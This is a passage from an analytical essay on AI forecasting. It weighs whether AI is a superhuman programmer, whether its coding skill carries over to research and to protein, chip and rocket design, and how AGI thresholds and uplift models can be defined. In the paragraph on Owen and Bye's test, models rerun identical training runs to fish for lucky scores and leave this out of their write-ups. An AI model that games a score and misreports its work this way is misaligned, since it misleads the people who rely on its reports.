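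Two other comparisons suggest the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

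Naam's comparison is rough. The extrapolations estimate METR's measure from models' scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in many ways besides messiness. Some gap is to be expected, given how much AI's results drop when tasks lack exact instructions and automatic grading, but its size is much less certain.

### Which meanings of "superhuman programmer" AI now meets

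AI is already superhuman, by most reasonable comparisons, at turning an exact description into working code, for programs up to at least moderate size. Nobody has shown that it is better than good engineers at programming in the broader sense, which also includes working out what the description should be and maintaining the code for years.

| What a superhuman programmer must do | Best evidence | Does AI do it now? |
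|---|---|---|
| Beat the best individuals at contest problems | AtCoder's 2026 finals | Yes |
| Rebuild an exactly specified program faster and more cheaply than a typical engineer | MirrorCode | Yes for many programs, if the estimates of human time are roughly right |
| Write changes that satisfy maintainers better than a typical professional's | FrontierCode 2.0 | Unclear without human scores |
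| Extend a program repeatedly better than good engineers | Snorkel AI's benchmark | Not shown, and the strict scores are low |
| Replace a leading company's coding staff (Automated Coder) | Anthropic's figures | Probably not |
| Do any coding task the best engineer does, far faster and more cheaply (Superhuman Coder) | All of the above | No |

The Automated Coder is the hardest of the later rows to judge. If Anthropic's staff are right about the fourfold gain, taking away their AI would cut their output by three-quarters, which is a strong reason to keep it. But losing its engineers would leave the company without the people who review Claude's code and step in when it goes wrong. In May, about a quarter of the most open-ended sessions did not clearly succeed without corrections. Anthropic also says large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue, in engineering as well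 as research. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps.

The Superhuman Coder is further off because it allows no exceptions. An AI can be 49 times as fast as an engineer at rebuilding a toolkit and still fail to qualify if the best engineer is better at one important kind of coding, such as changing a large system without leaving problems for the next person. The design definition is at least as demanding on this point if "superhuman ability to write programs" covers programs in general. AI would sooner meet a looser version that let people choose the goals and check the results, but people would then be supplying some of the skill.

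## Whether skill at programming carries over to designing technology

The design definition requires superhuman technology design as well as superhuman programming, so it matters whether an AI that becomes very good at programming will soon become good at designing things like engines and drugs too.

AI is a good technology to consider first because people build it mostly in software, so an AI that programs well already has most of the practical skills the work requires. But nobody knows in advance which change to a training method will help, so AI researchers also have to pick promising ideas, design experiments and interpret the results, which contest programmers mostly don't need to do. If an AI programs brilliantly but still can't improve AI, it is unlikely to do better at designing turbines, because it can't run those on its own computer.

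### Goals that people set

Anthropic gives each new model the same exercise of speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Automatic tests check that the program still works correctly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

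Anthropic warns against reading much into the number 52, which depends on how much the starting code can be improved and doesn't mean that real training could go 52 times as fast. The comparison with a person is more useful because both start from the same code, although it covers only the person's first day. Claude is clearly superhuman at this exercise, but the result is weak evidence about design because the exercise is still programming, and quite similar to the open-ended contests that OpenAI's system has won.

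A safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026 comes closer to original research. It asks how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, as might happen if people had to supervise AI cleverer than themselves. The score is the share of a performance gap that a training method recovers:

share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

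The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. A result of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and a result of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm.

Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days refining four of the most promising known methods and recovered 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents then spent five more days on the problem and recovered 97%. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, about seven times the researchers' 112 hours if the researchers worked eight-hour days. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or only about $22 an hour.

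In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe agents that came up with their own hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. The paper concludes that automating "this kind of research is already practical". The words "this kind" limit the claim, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and both models in the experiment were small. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

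In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training to reduce ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods reduced them significantly. However, public benchmarks already measured all ten, and Anthropic cautions that such measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in the real world.

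Research also involves many small decisions about what to try next. To test how well models make them, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Models were shown only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which was told how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's proposal and what the researcher had done. It chose the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

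Beating people at the moments when they went wrong is an easy test, as Anthropic acknowledges. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Suppose both figures apply to Mythos Preview, and a share q of a researcher's decisions are bad ones. Mythos Preview then makes the better choice more than half the time if

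0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.5

which requires q to be above 0.68. A researcher would have to go wrong on more than two-thirds of decisions before it made sense to hand all of them to the model. It could still be useful as a second opinion, since the researcher is free to ignore it.

### Measuring research taste

Choosing experiments well is a large part of research taste, on which the AI Futures Project's forecasts depend heavily. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark measures experiment design and interpretation on eight AI research problems, which Jaffe and Sherburn devised and keep secret.

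The AI under test describes its experiments in words. A second AI, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, so that taste is tested separately from coding. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They had the same limits and the same AI coder, but no AI help with designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard.

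An AI that matches the best expert's result in half the computing time is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 each on average, and the experts' cost $9,123, mostly because of salaries.

This is probably the best evidence so far that AI can beat good researchers at something other than writing code. An average of three experts per problem is a small sample of the profession, but using the best attempt makes the standard fairly demanding. The result also has some bearing on physical engineering, where experiments are expensive, because an AI that learned more from each experiment than people do would depend less on experiments being cheap.

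The problems do suit AI in one important way, because each comes with a program that typically returns a score in under ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that program on four of the problems, so models had to judge their own progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, and they might have done worse too.

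Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

Neither the models nor the experts did very original work on these problems. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' submissions by how much they added to published research, and it found no component in any of them that was new to the literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined existing methods and 8% modified an existing method.

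Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, whereas the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that if research taste at leading companies improved at the faster rate, the AI Futures Project model's estimate of the chance of a runaway process driven by taste alone would rise from 51% to 88%. They call this extrapolation naive, and their experiments are far smaller than the companies'.

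TasteVal doesn't test the ability to pick problems, which is hard to measure because researchers disagree about which ones to pick. Another benchmark, Anthropic's TASTE, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest setting, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Two tests that AI failed

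Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery as good as a recent real one, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The recent discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a training technique in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had been exposed to the paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, and each got 3,000 hours of computing and no internet access.

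On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check all of them.

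Newer models did better, probably because their training data included the paper. But GPT-6 Astra only partly reproduced the method, and Fable 5.1 abandoned it after several experiments went badly. This is surprising, because implementing a known method ought to be mostly programming, and it suggests that coming up with the idea isn't the only difficulty.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI a less clearly defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 in running costs for each question, plus computing for experiments. The original authors then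 graded Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

Opus 4.8 did almost all the engineering without help, including repairing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments. Its literature review impressed the authors, who found its first ideas similar to their own. But within ten hours it had dropped its most ambitious ideas because of small, weak experiments. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the authors later complained about, and the system's own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Opus responded by adding caveats rather than trying something else, and both runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The authors gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

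They knew that an AI had written the papers and could compare the papers with their own answers, which may have made them harsher. Some members of the team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the questions. The conference would also have rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers without reading them because they exceeded the length limit.

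### What separates the successes from the failures

The five tests differ in how much people decided beforehand and in whom they compared the AI with.

| Test | What the AI received | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed exercise | Working code, a goal and automatic checks | One researcher for 4 to 8 hours | 52 times as fast, against 4 times |
| Anthropic's safety project | A problem and a scoring method | Two researchers for a week | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
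| TasteVal | A problem, data and a quick scoring program | The best of at least two experts with the same computing | 2.3 times as efficient |
| Owen and Bye's test | A strong existing method to beat | A successful published method | At best 15% of its gain |
| Kirgis and colleagues' test | A research question | The standard of a leading conference | Two rejections |

A difference between models can't explain most of this. Opus 4.8, which produced both of the rejected papers, scored 0.84 on TasteVal, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78. It came close to the best experts on problems with a scoring program but did badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer.

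The lack of a score can't be the whole explanation either, because Owen and Bye's test had one. The models in that test needed a better idea than those already available, whereas good entries in TasteVal mostly combined known methods. AI seems to be superhuman at research when it has a reliable score that known methods can raise. It struggles to judge its own work without a reliable score, and it rarely finds a new method when known ones aren't enough.

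The failures also came in harder tests, where AI was compared with published breakthroughs. Researchers mostly publish the methods that worked, and their many failed attempts go unpublished. An ordinary researcher given 3,000 hours of computing and told to match a published breakthrough might well fail too. Kirgis and colleagues also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its poor result with Owen and Bye may partly reflect those limits. These tests show that AI can't yet be relied on to match a successful discovery, but they don't show that it is worse than a typical scientist.

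Anthropic thinks the missing ability may matter less than it seems. Ideas like the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI that could do only this work might still speed up research a great deal. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the leading companies' progress depends on open-ended research. Epoch AI has begun to study that question by listing over sixty tasks in AI research and rating how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. However, the list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and the ratings are Epoch AI's own opinion.

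### Proteins

Nobody can be sure that a physical design works until someone makes it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports an experiment that included this step. The models designed small proteins meant to stick to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Specialised biology models usually do this work. For one target, the GPT-6 model first proposed how its protein and the target protein might fit together, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would produce that fit.

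OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 of the designs, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for IL-17A, 8 for VEGF-A, 5 for PD-L1, 3 for IL-7Rα and 1 for TrkA. Every target had at least one success, but IL-17A accounted for more than half of the total.

The conventional baseline is RFdiffusion, a specialised model whose original paper reported a 19% success rate, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The comparison is rough, because that paper used a partly different set of targets and some targets are much harder than others. The GPT-6 designs also relied on specialised models to supply the amino acid sequences and select which candidates to test.

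In a second experiment, the models rewrote the amino acid sequences of proteins that already bound to their target, which is much easier than inventing a protein that binds. They redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound to the target.

The models did better on computer tests. In one, which involves designing a protein around a fixed structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A design that passes such a test may still fail in the laboratory, and even a protein that binds may be unstable or unsafe.

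Programming skill did carry over to protein design in this case, roughly as one would hope if programming were a source of generality. A model not built for biology wrote its own tools and produced working proteins. But it was not superhuman by any standard that matters to a drug company. A protein engineer today would use RFdiffusion or something newer, and nobody gave such an engineer the same five targets for comparison.

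### Chips and rockets

Chip design is the branch of engineering most like programming. Engineers describe a circuit in code, and software can check whether an altered circuit still computes the same thing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's agent AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a heavily optimised circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google planned to use the simpler version in a future AI chip. But Novikov and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AlphaEvolve* that the standard software engineers run later in the design process found the same saving independently.

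An older and bolder claim about chips led to a long dispute. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) reported that a Google system could arrange a chip's components in under six hours, with layouts at least as good as human experts'. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce this and found that older methods and commercial software usually did at least as well. Google's researchers replied that the critics had not first trained the system on earlier chips and had given it far less computing power.

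Google has used the system for several generations of its own chips, so it is evidently useful. Whether it beats a good engineer with the best commercial software depends on how much practice and computing each gets. Both sides of the dispute could measure a layout's quality by simulation, but they still disagreed.

Public evidence on mechanical design is thinner. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) had language models design amateur rockets in a flight simulator to reach a set altitude or land at a set spot. The leading models of the time had plenty of engineering knowledge but made poor use of the simulator's feedback, and they performed below human level. A much smaller model trained on the simulator beat both the leading models and the human experts. Its design skill was superhuman in that simulator, but this doesn't guarantee that the rockets would fly if built.

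### Why checking matters so much

The small rocket model improved because a computer could grade every attempt. Once trained, an AI can use the same grader to test its ideas. Most engineering has both a quick check like this and a slower, final one.

| Design | Quick check | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Faster training code | Run it and time it | The same |
| A new training method | Train a small model | Train a full-sized model |
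| A chip | Simulate it | Manufacture it and run it |
| A protein drug | Predict its shape by computer | Test it in the laboratory, then in patients |
| A rocket | Simulate a flight | Launch it |

Skill at programming carries over most easily near the top of the table, where the quick check and the final check give the same result. Further down, a designer can make many changes that improve the result of the quick check and learn months later that none of them works.

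The cheaper it is to test a design, the more often a designer can be wrong and still be useful. If each protein has a 10.9% chance of binding and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 will bind is 1 − 0.891^20, or about 90%. A laboratory can test hundreds, so a protein designer that is wrong eight times out of nine is still useful. The same error rate would be unacceptable for bridges, because the final test of a bridge design is to build it.

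A quick check also has to be accurate, because a thorough search will find its errors. EURISKO's fleets exploited the rule about crew sizes, and the models in Owen and Bye's test exploited random variation. If a simulator ignores metal fatigue, an AI that uses it to optimise designs may well produce parts that score highly but crack within a year. Greater skill at optimising makes this problem worse, so a superhuman programmer with a poor simulator could be a worse engineer than a cautious person with the same simulator.

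A good enough programmer might get round some of this by writing better simulators. An AI that predicts results accurately can also skip many experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess that repeats the last score and the minimum that random noise allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by late 2030. But a simulator of something new needs real measurements to show that it is right, and these can't be collected any faster unless apparatus gets much smaller and faster, as Drexler hopes.

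Familiar technology needs less physical testing. Engineers don't build a trial version of every bridge, because they have reliable theory and generous safety margins, and an AI could use the same theory. AI will therefore probably surpass people sooner at designing ordinary pumps than technology whose physics or biology people don't yet understand.

As AI makes ideas and designs easier to produce, testing them is likely to cause more of the delay. Even at Anthropic, which works mostly in software, staff who use Claude now have far more ideas than they can pursue. The company expects the skills of an AI that can automate AI research to transfer to the rest of science, but it also says that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

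### One threshold or two

The design definition describes at least two thresholds. AI is already superhuman at turning exact descriptions into code, but nothing comparable has happened in physical design. General models still need specialised tools to design proteins, the best-known result in chip design is disputed, and the AI system that designs rockets has outperformed people only in simulation.

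Someone who believes in a single general reasoning ability could reply that the gap will close quickly, because an AI that chooses experiments better than experts has learned something about how to investigate the world and will soon apply it to pumps and proteins. TasteVal partly supports this, since solvers do better on its problems if they learn a lot from a few experiments. But the drop in efficiency without a scoring program and the two rejected papers suggest that part of the skill depends on having somebody else define success.

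The two thresholds also don't match the two halves of the definition very well. Removing unneeded parts from a circuit is technology design, but software can check the result quickly. Maintaining a large program is programming, but it may take years to find out whether someone did it well. Forecasters would do better to separate designs that a computer can check quickly and accurately from those it can't. AI has surpassed people on much of the first group. For the second, the definition requires an AI with good enough judgement that its untested designs usually work.

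## How sharply the threshold can be drawn

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the *State of AI Report* every autumn. In it he makes predictions for the next twelve months, which he marks a year later. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how Benaich will mark it, because the report doesn't define AGI. Benaich's marking is otherwise fairly strict. He rated two of the previous year's ten predictions right, five partly right and three wrong, and when a prediction had several conditions, he judged it on all of them.

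The design definition would at least give Benaich something to mark. How well it would work depends on whether its boundary is exact, whether anyone could tell that a system had crossed it, and whether the remaining doubt makes much difference to the date. These questions are easy to confuse. Whether Brazil has an odd number of ants at noon today is an exact question that nobody can answer, while whether a man is bald can be unclear even to someone who has counted every hair on his head. A vague boundary hardly matters to a forecaster if AI passes through the whole unclear range in a month.

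### Changing one clause at a time

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and skilled forecasters, gives one of the most specific definitions of AGI in use. An AGI must be commercially available and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.

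Apply this to programming alone, and imagine a system that programs better than 95% of professionals on 92% of the tasks programmers do. It costs three times as much as a person, and an engineer spends half an hour a day answering its questions. It meets the institute's standard for that occupation, since the standard doesn't mention human help. Tightening any one clause reverses the verdict:

| Clause | Version the system meets | Version it fails |
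|---|---|---|
| Comparator | 90th-percentile professional | The best individual |
| Tasks | At least 90% | All |
| Cost | Up to five times a person's | Less than a person's |
| Human help | Allowed | None |

Each of the four clauses has two versions, which makes sixteen possible definitions, and the system meets only one of them. People do use the stricter versions. The Superhuman Coder milestone compares AI with the best engineer, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) asked about "unaided machines" that can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

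Even careful writers slip from one version of the definition to another. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's article uses the 90th-percentile professional as its standard, but a footnote summarises the definition as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The system in the example would meet only the main text's definition.

A percentage of tasks is also inexact because it depends on how the job is divided. Suppose a job has ten tasks and an AI can do nine of them, or 90%. If somebody splits the tenth task, "keep the service running", into five smaller ones, the AI can do 9 out of 14, or 64%. Weighting tasks by the hours they take avoids this, but engineers who use AI spend their hours differently from those who don't. The institute does keep the human standard fixed, by comparing AI with how well professionals performed in 2025.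 Otherwise the standard would keep rising as people got better AI tools.

### Why some cases stay borderline

More careful wording can't remove every borderline case. The ancient Greek paradox of the heap shows why. If ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then after 9,999 removals the single remaining grain must still be a heap.

The same reasoning applies to "superhuman programmer". A system that beats every professional at 10,000 kinds of programming task surely qualifies. Losing its ability at one obscure kind surely wouldn't disqualify it, and neither would losing one more. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that a system that could do only one kind of task would also qualify.

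Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some believe one particular grain makes the difference, although nobody can know which. Others think there is a range of cases in which "this is a heap" is neither definitely true nor definitely false, or is true only to some degree. A forecaster doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because all these views have the same practical consequence. Some systems are clear cases, and more testing won't settle the borderline ones, since the testers may already know everything relevant about them.

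The word "all" blocks the argument at its first step, because a system that loses the ability to do one task can no longer do all of them. The Superhuman Coder definition has this advantage, since it requires a system to do any coding task. But it also means that one trivial failure disqualifies a system that may have transformed the software industry. The phrase "coding task" is still vague, since somebody has to decide whether persuading a colleague to accept a change is part of coding.

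The threshold for general AI is also harder to draw than the threshold for a heap, because AI systems differ in range, quality, cost and independence, while heaps differ mainly in how much sand they contain. One system might beat the best engineers at 80% of tasks, and another might beat typical engineers at 98%. Until somebody decides how to weigh range against quality, neither system is closer to the threshold than the other.

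In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a method called explication, which replaces a vague concept with an exact one for a particular purpose. The everyday word "fish" once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them, because they could make far more generalizations about the animals that remained. Carnap wanted a replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and as simple as the other three requirements allow. It doesn't have to cover all the same cases, so the zoologists' concept can exclude whales.

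On this approach, a forecaster should choose a boundary for general AI that suits a purpose, as Muehlhauser did by filling in the blanks differently for different worries, rather than search for the true one. Majumdar's proof that generality is relative to a mix of tasks is then no obstacle, because the purpose determines the mix. The purpose also settles some arguments about what the definition should require. Somebody who wants early warning of recursive self-improvement can ignore whether the AI can design pumps but has to consider cost, since an AI too expensive to run in many copies wouldn't speed up research much. For somebody concerned with technological power, the AI must be able to design pumps, but it probably doesn't matter whether it costs three times an engineer's salary or six. The two main arguments for the design definition may therefore each need a different exact version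 of it.

Exactness and similarity often conflict, though. The easiest thresholds to check tend to be the ones that have moved furthest from what people meant.

### A list of tests

Matthew Barnett (2020) wrote a question for the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, that replaces general AI with four tests. Manifold's copy of the question preserves an older wording, in which a single system has to:

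- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose it and can send images and audio as well as text;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from ordinary instructions and with suitable robotic equipment;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large academic quiz and at least 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with only one answer allowed per problem.

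The system must also be "unified", which rules out a bundle of separate specialised programs. For example, it should be able to report on its progress while it builds the car.

The Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reports that by March 2026 Metaculus had dropped the quiz's 75% minimum for each subject and kept only the 90% average. The quiz has 57 subjects, so a system that scored 91% in 56 of them and 40% in the other would now pass with an average of 90.1%, though it would have failed under the old rule. The change probably made little difference to anyone's forecast, but forecasts from 2021 and 2026 are about slightly different events.

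These tests are much easier to check than "better than people at programming", but some cases still require judgement. Besides a full demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system could pass would count, as would a majority vote by Barnett and two AI experts. Greg Brockman's comment about GPT-6 Astra, "I do think we're there", wouldn't be enough, because it wasn't about these tests.

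The tests were more convincing as signs of general AI when nothing could pass any of them. APPS problems have exact descriptions and automatic grading, and AI became superhuman at that kind of programming while it still had trouble with other kinds. The list doesn't require superhuman ability, since at least some people can pass each test. It also doesn't require technology design, because building a model car means following someone else's design. A system could therefore pass without meeting the design definition. A system that designed jet engines better than any person could also fail the tests if it lacked good enough robot hands.

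The forecast date for "general AI" on Metaculus may thus depend mostly on robotics. The Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a "rigid model" that can't develop new abilities might pass. Traders put the chance that the Metaculus question is too weak at 76%, though they staked very little, and only in play money.

### A choice that no company will face

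The Automated Coder milestone has the opposite fault. It is close to what people mean by replacing programmers, but it is hard to test because it depends on whether a company would rather lose its human engineers or its coding AI. No company is likely to face that choice, because it can keep both. Managers asked to choose would be guessing about a kind of company none of them has run.

Forecasters therefore need a measurable substitute for it. The AI Futures Project started with METR's time horizons. Its forecasters guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, then projected when AI would reach it. In an August 2026 update, the project said this method had huge weaknesses. It conceded that nobody knew which time horizon would correspond to the milestone, and that it was "even unclear whether any finite value would".

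Perhaps no finite time horizon would mark the threshold, because a time horizon describes a success rate across many tasks. An AI could complete 80% of year-long jobs, or ten-year jobs, and still fail at every job of one essential kind. A company using it would then have to keep its engineers, however long the horizon became.

Forecasters have also revised their guesses about the right value. In early 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he then estimated, this brings the milestone forward by about six months. Revising an estimate on new evidence is reasonable, but it shows that the horizon was only a guess about where the milestone lay, not the definition of it.

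The forecasters don't agree on how to measure a task's length. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland expect different dates partly because they disagree about how to count work that many people do in parallel. A project that takes ten people a year could count as a one-year task or a ten-year task.

The same AI also has very different horizons on different kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, it seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's. The longest of these horizons is therefore 40 to 60 times the shortest, a gap of roughly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. An Automated Coder has to take over the work inside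 AI companies, where the horizon is shortest.

By August the AI Futures Project preferred coding uplift, mainly because its forecasters had a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring. They also tried the annual revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue is easier to check than either of the other measures, but it depends on prices, marketing and chip supply as well as the AI's programming ability.

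All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considered some reason for more confidence. It is a fairly weak reason, because the same few people chose the numbers for every method, and they acknowledge they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed.

### What the uplift model does with the doubt

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to an engineer's speed. The AI Futures Project's simplest model therefore follows the excess over 1, and assumes that this excess doubles every D months. If uplift is U₀ today, then after t months it is U, where

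U − 1 = (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/D)

Let U* be the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Putting U* in place of U and solving for t gives the waiting time:

months = D × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028. Other values give other waiting times:

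| What changes | Present uplift | Target uplift | Doubling time (months) | Wait (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Kokotajlo's medians) | 2 | 20 | 5 | 21 |
| Target from the project's full model | 2 | 32 | 5 | 25 |
| Bottom of METR's measured range | 1.04 | 20 | 5 | 44 |
| Top of METR's measured range | 1.2 | 20 | 5 | 33 |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate | 4 | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| Faster doubling | 2 | 20 | 3.5 | 15 |

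Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the milestone by less than four months, while varying the estimate of present uplift from 1.04 to 4 shifts it by two and a half years.

In the formula, doubling the target's excess over 1 adds one doubling time to the wait, and so does halving today's excess. Today's value matters more because people disagree about it much more. Estimates of today's excess run from 0.04 to 3, a factor of 75, whereas the two targets differ by a factor of only 1.6. The target would have to range from 20 to more than 1,400 to create as much uncertainty about the date. On this model, a forecaster would reduce that uncertainty more by funding a better trial of today's coding tools than by refining the definition.

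Small gains are important in the model. A tool that makes engineers 4% faster and one that makes them 20% faster are almost a year apart, though a manager might consider both only slightly helpful.

The doubling time is also uncertain. The project's main evidence is two surveys in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The excess over 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings at about two months each. The project lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was further ahead than the usual trend predicted. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who had the impression that progress was slower. The surveys also weren't quite comparable, since the 1.25 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the 4 is a geometric mean.

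The project argues that exaggeration by the staff wouldn't matter unless it had been getting significantly worse. This is true if they exaggerate the excess over 1 by a constant factor, but not if they exaggerate their total speed by a constant factor. Correcting the earlier survey for an error as large as the one in METR's first trial, a factor of about 1.5, turns the 1.25 into 0.83, which would mean that AI was slowing people down at the time. The excess would then start below zero, so it would have no doubling time.

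### If the last tasks are the hardest

The choice of threshold matters little in this model because uplift grows at a steady rate until it reaches the threshold. A long tail of hard tasks would slow that growth and make the choice matter more.

If using the AI took none of the engineer's time, an uplift of 20 would leave 5% of the work for people, and an uplift of 32 would leave about 3%. Getting from 20 to 32 would therefore require automating another 2% of the work. If that 2% is much like the rest, automating it should take a few months. But it may consist of rare and peculiar jobs with little training data and no quick way to check an answer, such as working out why a ten-year-old system fails once a month.

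Suppose that once AI has taken over the easiest 95% of the work, the share left for people halves only every five years. Uplift then takes more than three years to rise from 20 to 32. Now suppose that 4% of the work always needs a person. Uplift can never exceed 25, so a forecaster who set the threshold at 32 would have no date to predict, even though uplift would still reach 20.

The AI Futures Project assumes in its full model that no coding tasks will remain permanently beyond AI. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so it reaches 100% at a definite level of capability. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, people would always do some important coding tasks better than AI. The project considers this unrealistic, which seems right over the long run. The assumption also makes uplift grow faster than exponentially near the end, so the choice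 of threshold matters even less.

The model has a parameter for the length of the tail, but there is little evidence for choosing its value. The tasks in the tail are probably the ones that tests of AI cover worst, such as maintaining a large program for years or deciding what it should do. Anyone who expects a long tail has to specify which tasks count and how many failures to allow, while a looser definition is enough for someone who expects a short one.

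### A new estimate of the present

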